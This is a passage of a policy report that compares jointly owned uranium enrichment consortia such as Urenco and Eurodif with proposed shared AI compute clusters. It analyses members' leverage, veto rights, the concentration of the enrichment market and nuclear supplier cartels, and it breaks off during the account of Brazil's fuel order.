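# Scarce uranium enrichment and abundant AI compute: can a jointly owned AI cluster restrain its members?

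## What are enrichment consortia and AI clusters, and what gives a shared owner leverage?

An enrichment consortium is a uranium enrichment company or plant that parties from several states own jointly under a treaty or shareholders' agreement. The two best known are Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in 1970, and Eurodif, a French-led company founded in 1973. Writers on AI governance have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which several states (or states and firms) would jointly own a data centre or a linked set of them. This report calls such a facility a shared cluster.

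Joint ownership is attractive because the co-owners of a plant can set rules for it. But a co-owner who dislikes the rules may be able to avoid them by getting the same thing elsewhere. Few suppliers sold enriched uranium when the European consortia began. Today, large cloud companies, specialised rental firms and governments all hold AI chips, and much of that capacity is for hire. It is therefore unclear who, if anyone, a shared cluster can restrain.

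### Enrichment and its unit

Uranium from the ground is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily in a reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%, a plant has to separate them physically, in many small steps. Enriching uranium much further produces material for weapons, which is why governments watch enrichment plants closely.

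Power companies usually supply their own natural uranium and pay the enricher for the separation. The measure of that service is the separative work unit (SWU), which Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines as the standard measure of the effort needed to separate the isotopes. A thousand SWU make one tonne SWU. Two balances govern every order, one for the uranium as a whole and one for the uranium-235 in it:

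F = P + T
F·x_f = P·x_p + T·x_t

F is the feed of natural uranium, P is the enriched product, T is the depleted remainder (the tails), and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. A World Nuclear University training deck (2025) gives the example of a 1-gigawatt reactor, for which separating 140 tonnes of natural uranium into 20 tonnes of fuel material at 3.75% and 120 tonnes of tails at 0.2% takes 120,000 SWU. Reactors now use somewhat richer fuel, and World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts such a reactor's needs at about 140,000 SWU a year.

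The customer can trade some enrichment for natural uranium, or the reverse. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes either 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg. But extra natural uranium can't replace enrichment entirely, and the reactor needs fresh fuel regularly for as long as it runs.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Urenco grew out of a wish for independence from the United States, whose enrichment plants then supplied Western Europe. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, it pooled the centrifuge techniques that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed alone. Their governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. Its text, in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*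 (1971), entitles each state to an equal interest (Article I). A Joint Committee, in which each government has one vote, must agree unanimously on exports of technology and materials, licences, the siting of major plants and the make-up of the joint companies (Article II). No party may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the collaboration (Article III), and all three undertake not to help any state without nuclear weapons to get them (Article VI). Ownership is still divided into thirds. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch states hold one each, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE split the last.

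Eurodif began with President Pompidou's offer in November 1969 to build a plant with France's European neighbours, using gaseous diffusion, an older process that pumps uranium gas through membranes. The Belgian Senate's *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst met betrekking tot EURODIF* (1980), a bill to approve an international convention on the company, contains an official history. A study group formed in February 1972, the German, British and Dutch participants left to concentrate on centrifuges, and the remaining partners founded the company at the end of 1973. They chose to build a plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley with a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about a hundred large reactors, and it began producing in 1979. Sweden left soon after the founding and Iran took over its 10%. By 1980 France held about 51.5%, counting its part of a joint holding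 with Iran, Italy had 16.25%, and Belgium and Spain had 11.1% each. These shares had changed considerably over time. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 US report in which Italy still had 25%.

The two companies differed in how their partners depended on each other. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, against about 50 for a modern centrifuge, and is economical only in very large plants. France therefore needed partners who would provide capital and promise to buy the product, as SIPRI explains, and it got them without giving up control. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that French law alone governed the plant and that the other partners had no access to the technology. They had a claim on the product, but a partner that fell out with France would hold shares in a plant it could not copy.

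### AI clusters, and who owns them

The AI counterpart of the enrichment plant is the cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word for any amount of computing power ("compute") that can be treated as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice the chips are mostly close together in one large data centre, because they must constantly exchange results and distance makes that inefficient.

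AI clusters are used to train models and to run them. Training passes huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Running one copy takes far less compute than training, though a popular service runs a great many copies at once. A rule that covers only the place of training therefore leaves a gap, because anyone who takes the weights can use them on smaller and more scattered hardware.

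The computation in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2's. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A cluster's H100e is the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed, so 10,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 make 20,000 H100e.

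This resembles an enricher's plant capacity, measured in SWU a year, and for many purposes the two can be treated alike. But SWU add up wherever they come from. A utility can buy half its enrichment from one plant and half from another, and the reactor will run just as well. Ten rented lots of 2,000 H100e add up on paper to 20,000, but they will not train a model as one 20,000-H100e cluster does unless fast links join them. Frontier-scale compute therefore means enough *linked* chips to train a model comparable to the strongest of its day, an amount that rises every year. Linking could matter less if distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, improves. Belfield lists such advances among the developments that would weaken the case for his proposals.

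The owners of AI clusters discussed here fall into three groups. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. In national projects, a government pays for or commissions a cluster, usually for its own researchers, firms and ministries. AI developers without enough hardware rent more, often through long partnerships with a hyperscaler. A consortium with a shared cluster would be one more owner alongside these.

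### The comparison between uranium and compute

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of the comparison in an appendix. Miners dig ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into fuel or more dangerous material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and an inspector could in principle follow either. Each also has a quantitative measure, the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips. In this comparison, a single chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

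Chip production is also more concentrated than nuclear supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls sensitive goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Belfield repeats the figures, giving one to three companies at many steps, and bases his case for nuclear-style institutions partly on them. He was also a lead author of the earlier paper, so the two are not independent sources.

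Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between AI compute and enriched uranium is imperfect. A capable model has far more uses than a batch of enriched uranium, whose uses are fairly predictable. Chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. Model weights also have no good nuclear parallel. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, but someone with moderate expertise and a copy of the weights can skip the training.

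A further problem for a shared cluster is that the scarce position in AI belongs to the companies that make the chips and the tools for making them, and the chips are for sale. In enrichment, a utility could buy SWU but generally could not buy its own centrifuges, and even the part-owners of Eurodif and Urenco got no access to the technology. Had Urenco sold centrifuges to any utility that wanted them, its position would have been much more like that of a cluster owner today. So the analogy is a decent argument for control at the chip factory or the border, and a weaker one for expecting control from the joint owner of a data centre.

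Enriched uranium also differs from a trained model because a reactor uses it up. The customer has to return for more fuel, which gives the supplier another chance to insist on its conditions. A model stays trained, so the compute supplier doesn't get that repeated chance.

### Leverage

Leverage here means the most costly condition a party will accept rather than leave. For a party *i*:

L_i = V_i − (O_i − C_i)

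V_i is what membership is worth to *i*. O_i is the value of its outside option, the best it could do without the consortium by renting, building or buying from someone else. C_i is what leaving would cost it, in penalties, delay or lost investment. The party accepts a condition only if the condition costs it less than L_i. (At exactly L_i it has no reason to prefer either course.)

Suppose membership is worth 100 and there is no penalty for leaving. A member whose outside option is worth 20 would lose 80 by leaving, so it will accept conditions that reduce the value of its membership by up to 80. If its outside option is worth 90, it will accept a reduction of only up to 10, even though membership without the conditions is still worth 100.

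The leverage figure L_i limits the total loss that all the conditions together can impose on a member. A member with 10 to lose will accept one condition that takes away 6 but leave over a second of the same size. Exit costs can substitute for scarcity. If the member with the outside option of 90 would also lose 15 by leaving, its leverage figure rises from 10 to 25. The Treaty of Almelo has terms of this kind. No state could withdraw during the first ten years, and after that a state must give one year's notice (Article XV). Even then, its non-proliferation undertakings stay in force until the parties agree how to continue them (Article XVII). The treaty's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, lists no withdrawal.

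Members differ in their outside options, so a rule that applies to all of them has to be acceptable to the member with the best one. In an invented example, three members each get a benefit of 100 from the consortium, and a safety condition reduces each member's benefit by 30.

| Member | Outside option | Leverage with all three in | Leverage after C leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 45 |
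| B | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 90 | 10 | – |

C leaves at once, since 30 is more than 10, and takes its money and orders with it. Membership is now worth only 65 to the other two. B would have accepted the condition before, but it would now lose only 5 by leaving, so it leaves too. Only A remains, fully restrained. Whether one departure leads to others depends on how much each member brings. Eurodif needed capital and assured buyers, so a partner's departure was a real loss.

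Eurodif's early history shows how outside options make it easier for members to leave. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands could leave the study group because they had the Almelo project to go to. According to SIPRI, Sweden's existing needs were already covered by contracts with the United States and the Soviet Union when it withdrew. But the Belgian account gives a change in Swedish nuclear investment policy as the reason, so Sweden's case is weaker evidence. An outside supplier can also prevent a consortium from forming. In the 1950s the United States offered Western Europe cheap and plentiful enriched uranium, and the plan for a joint European plant lost its appeal.

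None of these values is purely financial. France had access to the same American offer but still built a national plant at Pierrelatte, because it did not want to depend on Washington and wanted material for its weapons. An estimate of American leverage over France based on the price of SWU would therefore have been badly wrong.

### Why a veto is something else

A veto is a member's right, under the founding agreement, to block a given use of the shared facility. Each Urenco government has one because the Joint Committee must decide unanimously. Leverage can also look like the power to say no, but rather than coming from the agreement, it comes from having something the other party cannot get elsewhere.

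Suppose one co-owner of a shared cluster wants to train a model without the safety tests the others expect, and a second co-owner vetoes the run. If the first can rent comparable capacity from a hyperscaler, it can train the model there without leaving the consortium, so it keeps the benefits of membership. If the run is worth 30 to it on the shared cluster and 27 on rented chips, it loses 3 because of the veto, which also delays the model slightly. If it could not rent chips and had no cluster of its own, the veto would stop the model and it would lose the full 30.

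An exclusivity clause closes this gap by having members promise not to do the restricted activity outside the shared facility. Article III of the Almelo treaty is such a clause for commercial centrifuge enrichment. It did not cover other processes, and Britain kept operating its old diffusion plant at Capenhurst until 1982.

A member also has leverage over the others when its departure would damage them, and can use it to extract concessions. Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, writes in a history of Urenco that most people expected the treaty to end if one state left, and that threats to cancel became a way of forcing decisions. His work was part of a project with groups that campaign against Urenco, so his account needs some caution, but the mechanism he describes is what the formula predicts.

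### Members, customers and outsiders

"Restraint" can have three different targets, and a consortium that manages one may fail entirely with another.

Members are the co-owners. The founding agreement binds them, they have a share to lose, and the formula applies to them directly. In a shared cluster, the members would be the participating states and perhaps some AI companies.

Customers buy the service without owning any of the plant. A supplier can write conditions into the contract and refuse to deliver, but how well this works depends on who else is selling. The United States tried this from the mid-1950s, supplying nuclear materials on condition of peaceful use, with its own inspectors to check. According to SIPRI, dependence on American enrichment was supposed to be central to this control. A shared cluster's customers would be the firms and researchers who rent time on it or use the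 models it trains.

A consortium has no leverage over outsiders, such as a hyperscaler that stays out or a rival state with its own cluster. They neither own a share of the cluster nor buy from it, so they have no membership to lose, and a veto inside the consortium does not affect them. Governments can still restrain outsiders by cutting off their chips, but any government that controls chip exports can do so whether or not it owns part of a cluster. Belfield proposes a jointly owned project, in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny advanced chips to states without a certified system of AI regulation.

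## How scarce was uranium enrichment, and who kept it scarce?

A customer who dislikes an enricher's conditions can buy from another enricher, or its government can build its own enrichment plant. Switching is easy if several sellers have spare capacity. Building a plant depends on technology, money and how other governments react. Enrichment services can therefore be scarce even where the ability to enrich is fairly common, and people who have studied the market disagree mostly about how common that ability is.

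### From one Western seller to four

Until the mid-1970s the US government's plants dominated supply to the Western world, according to a market review published around 2002 in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* (Rothwell 2009) goes further, describing a US monopoly in the West and a Soviet monopoly in the East. Soviet exports, and then the European consortia Eurodif and Urenco, ended US dominance. Eurodif's plant alone had the nominal capacity to meet close to a third of the world's reactor demand in 2002. Urenco grew much more slowly and had only 7% of world capacity in 1995. By 1990 most power companies could buy from any of four producers: the American enterprise, the Soviet one, Eurodif and Urenco.

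This complicates the use of Urenco and Eurodif as precedents for control, because they were the newcomers. Washington had meant to use Western Europe's dependence on American enrichment to enforce peaceful use, and the consortia gave European utilities other suppliers. In the leverage formula, they raised the outside option O_i of every customer of the United States. Neither consortium ever held the position the Americans held in 1970, and their own customers could buy from the Americans or the Russians instead.

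Counting plants doesn't settle how much choice a buyer has, though. In 2002 the world's enrichers had a nominal capacity of over 50 million SWU a year against demand of 35 million, and yet an American utility looking for a new contract had practically one seller. That seller was USEC, the privatised successor to the government enterprise. The reasons were almost entirely political:

- Russia had up to 20 million SWU of cheap centrifuge capacity, but a trade case from the early 1990s had closed the American market to its commercial SWU.
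- In November 2001 the US Department of Commerce set duties of 32% on Eurodif's product.
- Urenco got a duty of only 2%, but it had already sold nearly everything it could make for the next several years.

American prices rose from $86 to $107 per SWU between the start of 2001 and the middle of 2002, while European prices rose only towards $90. USEC itself produced only 12% of the 10.4 million SWU delivered to American utilities in 2001. Much of the rest came from Russian weapons uranium, blended down to reactor grade, which USEC had the sole right to resell. So governments can make a plentiful product scarce for a particular group of customers within a few years. In this case the result was a higher price for a protected company, and it had nothing to do with safeguards.

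### Four firms, and the cost of being small

Rothwell's paper measures how concentrated the industry was. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

A hundred equal firms give 100, two equal firms give 5,000 and a monopoly gives 10,000. At the time, the authorities treated anything above 1,800 as concentrated. These are Rothwell's figures for shares of world capacity:

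| Enricher | 1995 | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEC (United States) | 39% | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| Tenex (Russia) | 29% | 41% | 45% | 47% |
| Areva, including Eurodif (France) | 22% | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Urenco | 7% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| JNFL (Japan) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CNNC (China) | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| HHI | 2,900 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 3,000 |

The index hardly moved in thirteen years, although the largest producer changed from an American company to a Russian one. By 2008 Areva and Urenco got their centrifuges from the same manufacturer, which was some reason to count them as one firm. Doing so raises that year's index to 3,600. For 2020 Rothwell forecast 3,500, or 4,200 with Areva and Urenco combined, which is not far from the index for a duopoly.

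These are shares of capacity, but customers care about how much is for sale. Rothwell quotes a credit analyst's 2006 estimate that Tenex had about half the world's capacity but only 24% of sales to actual users. The index therefore overstates Russia's power over customers and probably understates the Western firms' power.

Economies of scale partly explain why there were so few enrichers. Rothwell compared five centrifuge plants that companies were planning or building in the United States, France and Brazil, and found that capital cost rose with capacity to the power of 0.76. Doubling a plant's size raises its construction cost by about 70%. A similar estimate for staff gave an exponent of 0.43, so a plant twice the size needs only about a third more people. The small Brazilian plant's cost per SWU was nearly three times the average for plants with Urenco's technology. Five plants is a very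 small sample, and the Brazilian one also used the least mature machines, so the estimate can't separate the extra cost of being small from the extra cost of being new, but a country starting from nothing would pay it either way.

Governments also kept enrichment scarce. The old diffusion plants were so large and used so much electricity that states without nuclear weapons did not seriously consider building them. Centrifuges made much smaller plants competitive. But by then, Rothwell argues, the countries that hosted enrichment firms were strongly discouraging others from starting, for fear that nuclear weapons would spread. The four firms therefore gained from what he calls "the exercise of national power to prevent entry into this market", although stopping the spread of weapons was not their business.

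Rothwell's price figures show the size of the gain. In his reconstruction of the market for 2010, about a quarter of supply (Russian) cost under $60 per SWU to produce, a quarter (Urenco's) cost between $60 and $100, and the remaining half came from diffusion plants that cost over $100. The world needed some of that expensive half, so its cost set the price for everybody, at about $160. With free entry, cheap centrifuge plants would have driven the diffusion plants out much earlier. Rothwell expected the price to fall to about $100 once they closed. He puts the likely error in his cost estimates at 10 to 20%, which is much smaller than the gap between $60 and $160.

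Rothwell's remedy is some form of international regulation. It would keep the industry concentrated enough that no dangerous newcomer appears, and diverse enough that no national group can dictate prices, contract terms or non-proliferation policy. This matters to anyone hoping to use a consortium as an instrument of control, because Rothwell favors a market in which no single supplier could impose its own conditions.

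### The market in 2026

Enrichment has been scarce at some times since then and plentiful at others. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the long-term price was flat at $158 to $160 per SWU from April 2010 to August 2011. It then fell for about two years, because enrichers had more capacity than reactors could use and reactors were having long outages. World requirements were 41.8 million SWU in 2012.

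Enrichment prices are rising again. UxC, a nuclear fuel market consultancy, headlined its summer 2026 survey with the finding that they were at "incentive levels", meaning high enough to make a new plant worth building. Urenco also reported steadily rising spot prices in its annual results, which World Nuclear News covered in *Urenco reports order book at record levels*.

Four companies still hold nearly all the capacity: Rosatom (the Russian state company that owns Tenex), Urenco, China's CNNC and Orano (formerly Areva's fuel business). The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, puts their combined share of commercial capacity at about 95%, and Rosatom's alone at 44%, or 27.1 million SWU a year. On Rothwell's index, a 44% share contributes 1,936 points, which exceeds the old American threshold by itself. The table combines the Russian figure with figures for Urenco and Orano from *Plans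 to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, and with estimates for China that Zhang (2026) made from satellite images.

| Company | Capacity, million SWU a year | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | about 27 | – |
| Urenco | about 13 at its Dutch, German and American plants, with a British plant in addition | to about 17 at the same three plants by 2036 |
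| CNNC | about 11 | to about 16 once three new plants are running |
| Orano | 7.5 | to 10, starting in 2028, and a further 7.4 planned in Tennessee |

If Rosatom adds no capacity while China adds its five million SWU, the Russian share drops to around 40%. That wouldn't necessarily give buyers outside China a new supplier. Zhang estimates that 14.4 million SWU a year, the Chinese total without the newest plant, would serve reactors with a combined output of 110 gigawatts, which is what China plans to have by 2030. Most of the Chinese growth therefore looks meant for domestic use. An analyst whom S&P Global quoted in June 2026 called Russia one of the few suppliers that could arrange a large additional delivery, but added that outsiders don't know how much of its capacity is uncommitted and that sanctions complicate any sale. A European or American utility that wants to avoid both countries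 is left mainly with Urenco and Orano.

Their new capacity will also take years to build. Urenco began adding 2.1 million SWU to its New Mexico plant in August 2026 and expects the first output in 2032 and full output in 2036, even though it is an experienced company building on a site it already runs. The United States once enriched uranium for the whole Western world. It now depends on Urenco, a European consortium, which told POWER magazine that its New Mexico plant covers about a third of American demand.

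High prices have drawn new firms into enrichment, but no new countries. IPFM lists several newcomers, including General Matter, Global Laser Enrichment and the engineering company BWXT, and all of them plan to build in the United States. The established companies on the list are expanding there and in France, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. Economies of scale would explain an absence of small plants, but not why no large industrial economy without an enrichment plant is on the list. The attitude of governments seems a likelier reason for that.

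### Buyers, suppliers and a cartel

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) has the most developed explanation of how governments kept enrichment scarce even though several of them had plants and technology to sell. It describes the market for nuclear technology, meaning reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel), rather than the market for SWU. The participants in the technology market are buyers, suppliers and great powers. Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to stop sales that could lead to a bomb.

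Her argument begins with a seller who has rivals. It fears losing the customer, and the customer knows it. A buyer who invites four of ten possible suppliers to bid can choose from 210 different groups. It may not even need an auction, since a seller negotiating alone knows that others exist. Competition lowers prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme, and it brings better equipment. It also loosens the terms, because a supplier known for strict inspections loses contracts to a less strict one and so comes under pressure to relax its own.

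The great powers can break this chain by pushing the suppliers to form a cartel. Its members agree not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to states that lack them, and they attach the same inspections to whatever they do sell, so a buyer gets the same terms from every supplier. Any member can block a sale.

Gheorghe argues that the great powers' ability to organise such a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how bitterly they compete. A single dominant power can do so most easily, and two can manage if relations between them are tolerable. Several hostile powers will struggle, because each can block the rest and has reasons to undercut them.

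India is her example of a market without a cartel. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to provide a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then made sure the Americans heard what the Soviet Union could offer. They did the same with France and Britain, and took a British reactor design that was better than the French one and left India more control. India refused international inspection of its imported facilities. It used a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology to produce the plutonium for its nuclear test of May 1974.

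The test led directly to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1975 with Britain's support, and in January 1976 its members adopted guidelines to refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. Any such sale would bring intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme became known in 1991, the United States pressed the group to go further. The members banned sales of these plants outright, extended the list of controlled goods, and agreed to require full-scope safeguards on new transfers, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones.

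France and West Germany resisted joining at first, and it took American and Soviet pressure to bring them in. Both were looking for export business, and France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. France led Eurodif and West Germany was one of Urenco's three founders, but membership in a multinational enrichment company evidently did not make either government cautious about selling plants elsewhere.

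South Korea's experience shows how the cartel worked, and how a country can use the offer of a shared facility as a bargaining chip. Seoul wanted a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States tried to lure it away from the French plant by proposing a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korean officials liked the idea because they could play it off against the French offer. Washington noticed this and turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw in return for compensation, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to cut funding for reactors it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981.

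### How good is the evidence for the cartel?

Gheorghe supports the theory with a chronology of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014. She identified the supplier of every research reactor (774), power reactor (671) and enrichment or reprocessing plant (254) in the world, drawing on twenty archives and on sources in eight languages. She then compares three periods:

| Period | Great powers | Cartel | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
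|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | two, in intense rivalry | none | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | two, in milder rivalry | Suppliers Group founded | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | one | Suppliers Group strengthened | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The periods are 30, 16 and 24 years long, and the seven early states include the United States and Britain, which are missing from Gheorghe's list of nuclear powers that drew on the market. Without them, the rate fell only from one state every six years to one every eight. The fall in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants after 1975 is much better evidence, as is her observation that no state that began seeking the bomb between 1975 and 1990 got one. A few countries did get around the group by dealing with suppliers outside it, as North Korea and Iran did with Pakistan, but she takes the rarity of such deals as a sign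 that the group worked.

The political scientist Early (2020) finds Gheorghe's case partly persuasive but thinks a simpler explanation fits the same data. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones, the test ban treaty and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on export controls accumulated over the period, and together they may have had the effect Gheorghe attributes to the balance of power. Early also suggests that nuclear states learned from experience. They shared technology freely in the 1950s because they underestimated the danger, but India's test shocked them, and they would not have resumed sharing so freely whatever the state of great-power relations. Because détente and the Indian test came at nearly the same time, data on three periods and ten countries can't separate these explanations.

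In both accounts, governments acting together kept enrichment scarce by restricting the sale of plants. The disagreement between them therefore matters little for who was responsible, but it does matter for how long the scarcity will last. Gheorghe expects cartels to weaken as the world moves towards several competing great powers, and repeats this view in a later book, *Market of Doom*, a wider history of the more than thirty states that have sought the bomb. Early points out that this forecast is the only part of the theory that would distinguish it from its rivals, and that testing it would take ten or twenty years. The building plans of 2026 are not evidence either way, because they all concern countries that already enrich.

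### Was the technology ever out of reach?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine, without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. His argument challenges the assumption, made throughout this section so far, that a state which cannot buy an enrichment plant will have trouble getting one. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, so a state might build one unnoticed.

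Scott Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article. He thinks access to technology once constrained states but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, as the technology stood still and states' general industrial competence kept growing. According to MIT News, he concluded that the non-proliferation policies in force when he wrote would not have stopped these past programmes. He advises putting less effort into controlling supply and more into addressing states' reasons for wanting weapons.

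This is a serious challenge to the idea that the Nuclear Suppliers Group made enrichment scarce, since Kemp finds that the constraint was disappearing as the group was starting work. But his sample includes only countries that tried to build centrifuges. It shows that many of them succeeded with modest means, not how many governments considered the likely expense and reaction from Washington and never began. A working centrifuge programme also doesn't amount to a commercial plant. Some of the help was involuntary. Rothwell recounts that Pakistan's network stole centrifuge technology from Urenco in the 1970s and later sold or traded it to others, so the technology spread partly from one of the two model consortia.

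Kemp and Gheorghe disagree most directly about why some countries gave up. Gheorghe counts twelve states between 1975 and 1980 that were seeking the bomb or the ability to make one quickly, and believes many would have succeeded without the Suppliers Group. On Kemp's view they could have built centrifuges anyway, so those that stopped must have stopped for some other reason. Gheorghe stresses that South Korea ran out of suppliers, and that its own enrichment experiments could not produce enough material for a bomb. But those were laboratory experiments, which don't show what a determined centrifuge programme might have done. Several of the measures that moved South Korea, such as the threat to its reactor funding and to all nuclear trade with the United States, gave it more to lose by continuing, but did not make the project less feasible. They worked on South Korea's motives, which is where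 Kemp would direct policy, so Gheorghe's best case for the cartel partly supports his view.

A third possible explanation is market economics. Sokolski (2010), in *Nuclear Power, Energy Markets, and Proliferation*, thinks it did more than any other force to keep most states from the bomb, and complains that security analysts rarely mention energy economics. Nuclear power was expensive, so fewer countries built the civilian industry that would have brought them close to a weapon. The claim is hard to test against the other explanations, but it fits well with Rothwell's finding that small plants are costly. Peter Jenkins, who reviewed the article sympathetically in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, observes that Americans in the field have argued over supply controls since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to end the argument.

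### What a customer stood to lose

There is strong evidence that commercial enrichment has been scarce. There was one Western seller until the 1970s and there have been about four sellers worldwide since, with high barriers to entry. There is much weaker evidence that states were unable to enrich uranium themselves, and that claim has probably been false for most industrial countries since the 1970s. A rough calculation with Rothwell's figures shows how this combination affected leverage.

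Suppose a country with one large reactor needs 120,000 SWU a year. It can buy them at $100 each, one estimate of the price in a competitive centrifuge market, or make them in a small plant at home for $300 each. Enriching at home would cost an extra $24 million a year. If only money mattered, the country would accept conditions on its purchases that cost it up to that amount. But $24 million a year is very little to a government that badly wants independence or a weapon.

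Leaving was risky because a country might lose reactor contracts and finance, lose nuclear trade with the United States, face sanctions and quarrel with an ally. In the leverage formula, these consequences are part of C_i, the cost of leaving. Governments controlled them, rather than enrichment companies, and the same consequences applied whichever enricher the country had been buying from.

A condition that only one supplier imposes is weaker still. If Urenco alone had insisted on some unusual restriction, a customer could have moved to Eurodif, USEC or Tenex at roughly the same price once its contract ran out, without building its own plant. Existing contracts can delay such a move. Nuclear Engineering International noted that 94% of the SWU that American utilities received in 2001 came under long-term contracts. Switching is harder when the other sellers have no spare capacity, as was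 the case for Urenco in 2002. In a tight market like that of 2026, a customer may have to wait years for a replacement, and during that time even a supplier acting alone can demand much more.

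## What did Urenco and Eurodif obtain with their leverage?

In the late 1970s, Urenco had a chance to impose strict conditions on Brazil, which had ordered fuel for two reactors. The Netherlands, one of Urenco's three owners, wanted much tighter safeguards than Britain and West Germany did, and the argument lasted until September 1978. Eurodif's main dispute was with one of its shareholders, Iran, which held a tenth of the company and never received any uranium from it.

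### Brazil's order

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power plants in Brazil over fifteen years and to hand over the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. The deal was worth about 12 billion Deutschmarks. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra 2021) traces the deal through German and Brazilian archives. Brazil wanted its own enrichment plants partly because American export restrictions had made it hard to buy enriched uranium abroad.

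Brazil's first choice was Urenco's centrifuge, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the export. Britain also lodged a diplomatic protest when West Germany asked to export it. West Germany then offered the jet nozzle process, developed at Karlsruhe, which forces uranium gas mixed with a lighter gas round a tight curve. The exclusivity clause in the Treaty of Almelo covers only the gas centrifuge, so Britain and the Netherlands had no right to block this sale. West Germany was in much the same position as the co-owner in the earlier example who rents chips after a veto.

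The veto did hurt Brazil, because the substitute, the jet nozzle, used enormous amounts of electricity and nobody has yet shown that it can work commercially. Peter Hermes, who led the German negotiators, wrongly thought the inefficiency would make the process hard to misuse for weapons. South Africa had licensed the same technology in 1974 and later used it to make nuclear explosives.

The nozzle plants would take years to build, and Brazil needed fuel in the meantime. Urenco therefore contracted with Nuclebras, Brazil's state nuclear company, to supply the Angra II and III reactors from 1981. The treaty requires a unanimous decision on exports of material, so any one of the three governments could stop the delivery.

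### The Dutch conditions

Britain was fairly easy to satisfy once Brazil signed a safeguards agreement with West Germany and the IAEA in February 1976. The Dutch government refused to approve the export unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Brazil had long criticised as discriminatory.

The Dutch worried mainly about the plutonium Brazil could extract by reprocessing the used fuel. In January 1977 Dutch officials argued that Brazil could build a "crude explosive device" this way even under full safeguards, as India's test had suggested. Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's statute provided for the agency to manage plutonium storage, but no such system existed. Brazil regarded any special arrangement by foreign governments as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

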